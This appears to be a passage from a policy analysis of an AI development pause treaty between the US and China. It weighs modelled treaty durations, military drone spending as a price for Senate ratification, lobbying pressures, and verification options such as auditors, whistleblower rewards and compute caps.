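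Computing power also affects how long an agreement can last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but keep acquiring chips. If the follower secretly resumes on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it resumes after two years, it has far more chips and needs only 5.7 months, so the leader has less time to find out and respond. Deterring a secret advance then takes more monitoring, and the agreement stops being worthwhile when the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause. In Gan's example, this happens at 18.9 months, when the follower would need 6.9 months to catch up.

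| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The follower doubles its computing power at the start | 12.9 |

The last row is derived from Gan's model but is not one of Gan's results. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so one extra doubling brings the model's timeline forward by six months. China might add such a doubling to match an American readiness programme. The American programme could also shorten the agreement directly. Gan's main example fixes the leader's time to a decisive breakout at 12 months, but if that time also shrinks as the leader adds chips, the agreement ends sooner. The numbers illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. They also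 leave out the secrets that inspections might reveal, which Vaynman and Volpe consider very important.

Supporters of military spending reject the idea that American programmes provoke foreign ones. The National Institute for Public Policy complains that critics have made this charge since the early 1960s, and that it survives because few people know the history of Soviet-American competition (NIPP, 2021). The institute favours nuclear modernisation, but its argument is plausible for drones, which China would probably build whatever Congress did. The argument applies less well to readiness programmes. Beijing might mistake an American exercise for the start of a breakout, and that mistake could end the treaty even if neither country wanted an arms race.

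### Faster work on weapons, cyber tools and surveillance

If a treaty kept money and engineers out of general AI, they could move into narrow military systems. Something similar happened after the 1963 test ban treaty, when American underground tests grew much larger, and after SALT I, when the Navy began developing a cruise missile that later negotiators struggled to limit.

The Pentagon is already expanding its work on autonomous weapons without a treaty. In a memo reported in July 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two weeks later he was asking for $50 billion to mass-produce drones (Oliverio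 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). By early December an internal memo had set deadlines for establishing the command (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Hegseth has the organisation but not yet the $50 billion, so a president who needed the Pentagon's support for an AI treaty could offer to help get the money through Congress. The first effect would probably be more drones sooner. Larger budgets could also pay for weapons that choose their own targets for longer without a human operator, which would raise the risk of accidents and of fighting too fast for commanders to follow.

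Cyber and surveillance tools would be easier to hide than drones. An intelligence agency could adapt an existing model to find flaws in foreign software, or train a narrow one to follow a face or a vehicle across thousands of cameras. Both could fall within MIRI's limits. Budgets for such work are often secret, so senators would have trouble judging what they had agreed to fund.

Scher and colleagues list mass surveillance, large cyberattacks and weapons that encourage a first strike among the dangers of advanced AI. They think humanity could probably survive these dangers but might not survive losing control of a superintelligence. Someone who agrees could accept faster work on drones and surveillance in exchange for a ban, but someone who thinks superintelligence is remote, or who worries more about war between nuclear powers, might reasonably consider this a bad trade.

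The added spending may be less worrying because the Pentagon would build most of these systems anyway. The new command and the $50 billion request both came before any treaty, so only spending beyond them would be an effect of the bargain. A ban could also make some weapons safer, because engineers can test a target recogniser against a fixed list of objects and conditions more easily than they can test a general model, which may behave unexpectedly when its instructions change.

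### Who would defend the spending later

The MX and the stockpile stewardship programme both continued after the treaties they were meant to help ratify had failed. An AI bargain would send money to organisations that are still being set up, including the Autonomous Warfare Command and the office managing unmanned systems. Once these had staff, contracts and bases in particular states, members of Congress from those states would have reason to protect them.

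Congress needs little encouragement to add military spending. McDougall (2026) reported in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* that by August 2026, three of the four House and Senate committees working on the fiscal 2027 defence request had drafted their own versions. The Senate Appropriations Committee said its version provided about $92 billion more than the discretionary request, for priorities that include drones and defences against them.

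Companies would add to the pressure. Kreps and colleagues write that few interest groups take part directly in debates over nuclear treaties, and that those that do are mostly ideological. AI developers and chipmakers would have far more money at stake. They could earn it from permitted military work during a treaty, then use the same staff and equipment for general AI as soon as the treaty lapsed.

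A fixed expiry date would make this easier. Finke points out that developers who expected an agreement to lapse could use its last months to prepare for faster work, and that lobbyists would know exactly when to press governments not to renew it. A readiness programme would pay for some of that preparation. It could also leave the country with a government centre for training frontier models, which it did not have before the treaty, and staff who had spent years waiting to use it.

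But spending needs supporters to last. An AI readiness programme might fade if its staff had little to do, as the one for atmospheric testing did. A data centre would be easier to repurpose, though, than the test facilities on Johnston Island. Supporters can also protect a treaty. Finke notes that some groups may work to keep an agreement in force even after AI development has become safe. Contractors whose narrow systems would lose customers to general AI are obvious candidates.

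### What the money could do for the treaty

Better monitoring is the clearest benefit. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement last more than a year longer. Scher lists 28 ways to verify compliance with a ban on AI research, and several rely more on people than on technology. Governments could place permanent auditors inside AI companies, as the American nuclear regulator has done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. They could also reward whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who reported financial wrongdoing. Both methods would cost little compared with a fleet of drones.

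Readiness creates dangers, but it could also make a treaty more durable. In Gan's model, an agreement lasts longer when the response to cheating is quicker. A government that knows it can catch up has less reason to leave the treaty at the first rumour of cheating. Catch-up times in Gan's example run from about 6 to 12 months, so a team that could restart training in three months would often be fast enough. Cutting that to three days would add little protection and make the team look much more like a breakout force.

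Permitted spending could also strengthen defences. Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI can attack computer networks before anyone has used AI to secure them. If a treaty held general models at their current level, governments could use the time to secure hospital, power and military systems. Unlike some of what the Pentagon might request, this work would help even if the treaty later failed.

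Scher informally estimates that making advanced AI research illegal would reduce the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If 20,000 people do this work now, the remaining effort would equal the full-time work of 200 to 2,000 people. Some of them would be hard to find, especially those working for a government in secret. Well-paid permitted jobs could draw others away from unregulated projects. In Gan's example, matching safety research by both countries makes the agreement last more than six months longer. But the same jobs would also keep together people able to restart the forbidden work. Employing them on inspections or on the safety of existing models would be safer than having them practise for the treaty's collapse.

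### Ways to shape the bargain

A president could reduce the harm by choosing what to fund and attaching conditions. The conditions would reassure Beijing but make the money less attractive to the senators it was meant to win over. The vote estimates here are guesses based on what senators and the Joint Chiefs wanted in earlier cases.

The money should go first to verification and defence. Gan's results support this order, though they concern what makes an agreement last, not how to get one through the Senate. Adding inspectors would lose a treaty hardly any votes, but the money might not win many either. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs set a looser standard for detection than for testing or readiness, and in 1979 Nunn wanted a larger defence budget. A president a few votes short would probably still have to fund weapons too. "Defence" would also need a careful definition, because a tool that finds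 flaws in American networks can find them in Chinese ones.

One option is to cap the computing power that permitted programmes may use. Scher and colleagues are the clearest published advocates of caps. Under their draft, a country that wanted to train a model with more than 10²² FLOP would have to give an international body all the code and supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The body could allow larger runs for uses it considered safe, but the United States and China could each veto its decision. If these rules applied to weapons, they would let China veto some Pentagon research, and the president could lose nearly every hawkish vote, including those of the most likely endorsers.

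A domestic cap would lose the president fewer Senate votes, perhaps only those of senators who opposed any limit on the Pentagon. Congress could limit the total computing power of permitted military programmes and have American auditors with security clearances check it. China would have to trust those auditors, so the cap would reassure Beijing less. Even so, if both countries held their computing power steady, catch-up times in Gan's model would stop shrinking.

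The MIRI draft again goes furthest on disclosing the programmes to the other side. Each government would have 120 days to register the location, type and number of chips in every large cluster, then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. These rules would be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's movable computing containers. The 1991 START treaty set a precedent for sharing sensitive locations by including a confidential exchange of coordinates and site diagrams for strategic weapons. Many senators would accept disclosing sites and chip totals if Russia's acceptance of inspections under START reassured them that such exchanges can work. Far fewer would accept telling China what each military system was for. The armed services and intelligence committees would be the most likely to object, and a president would need supporters on both.

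**Ending the funding if the treaty ends** would give the beneficiaries a reason to preserve the treaty, but it would probably lose the most votes. It would mean cutting military spending just after a rival had cheated or withdrawn, when most senators would want to increase it. The timing would also be awkward, because Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, while Congress normally sets budgets once a year. No writer on AI treaties seems to have advocated this idea in print.

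A milder version would release the money for new weapons only after the treaty came into force, and would require a fresh vote on the readiness programme if the treaty ended. Fewer senators would object, because there would be no automatic cut. A senator in Kyl's position could no longer count on the money after voting no, unless a later Congress provided it anyway.
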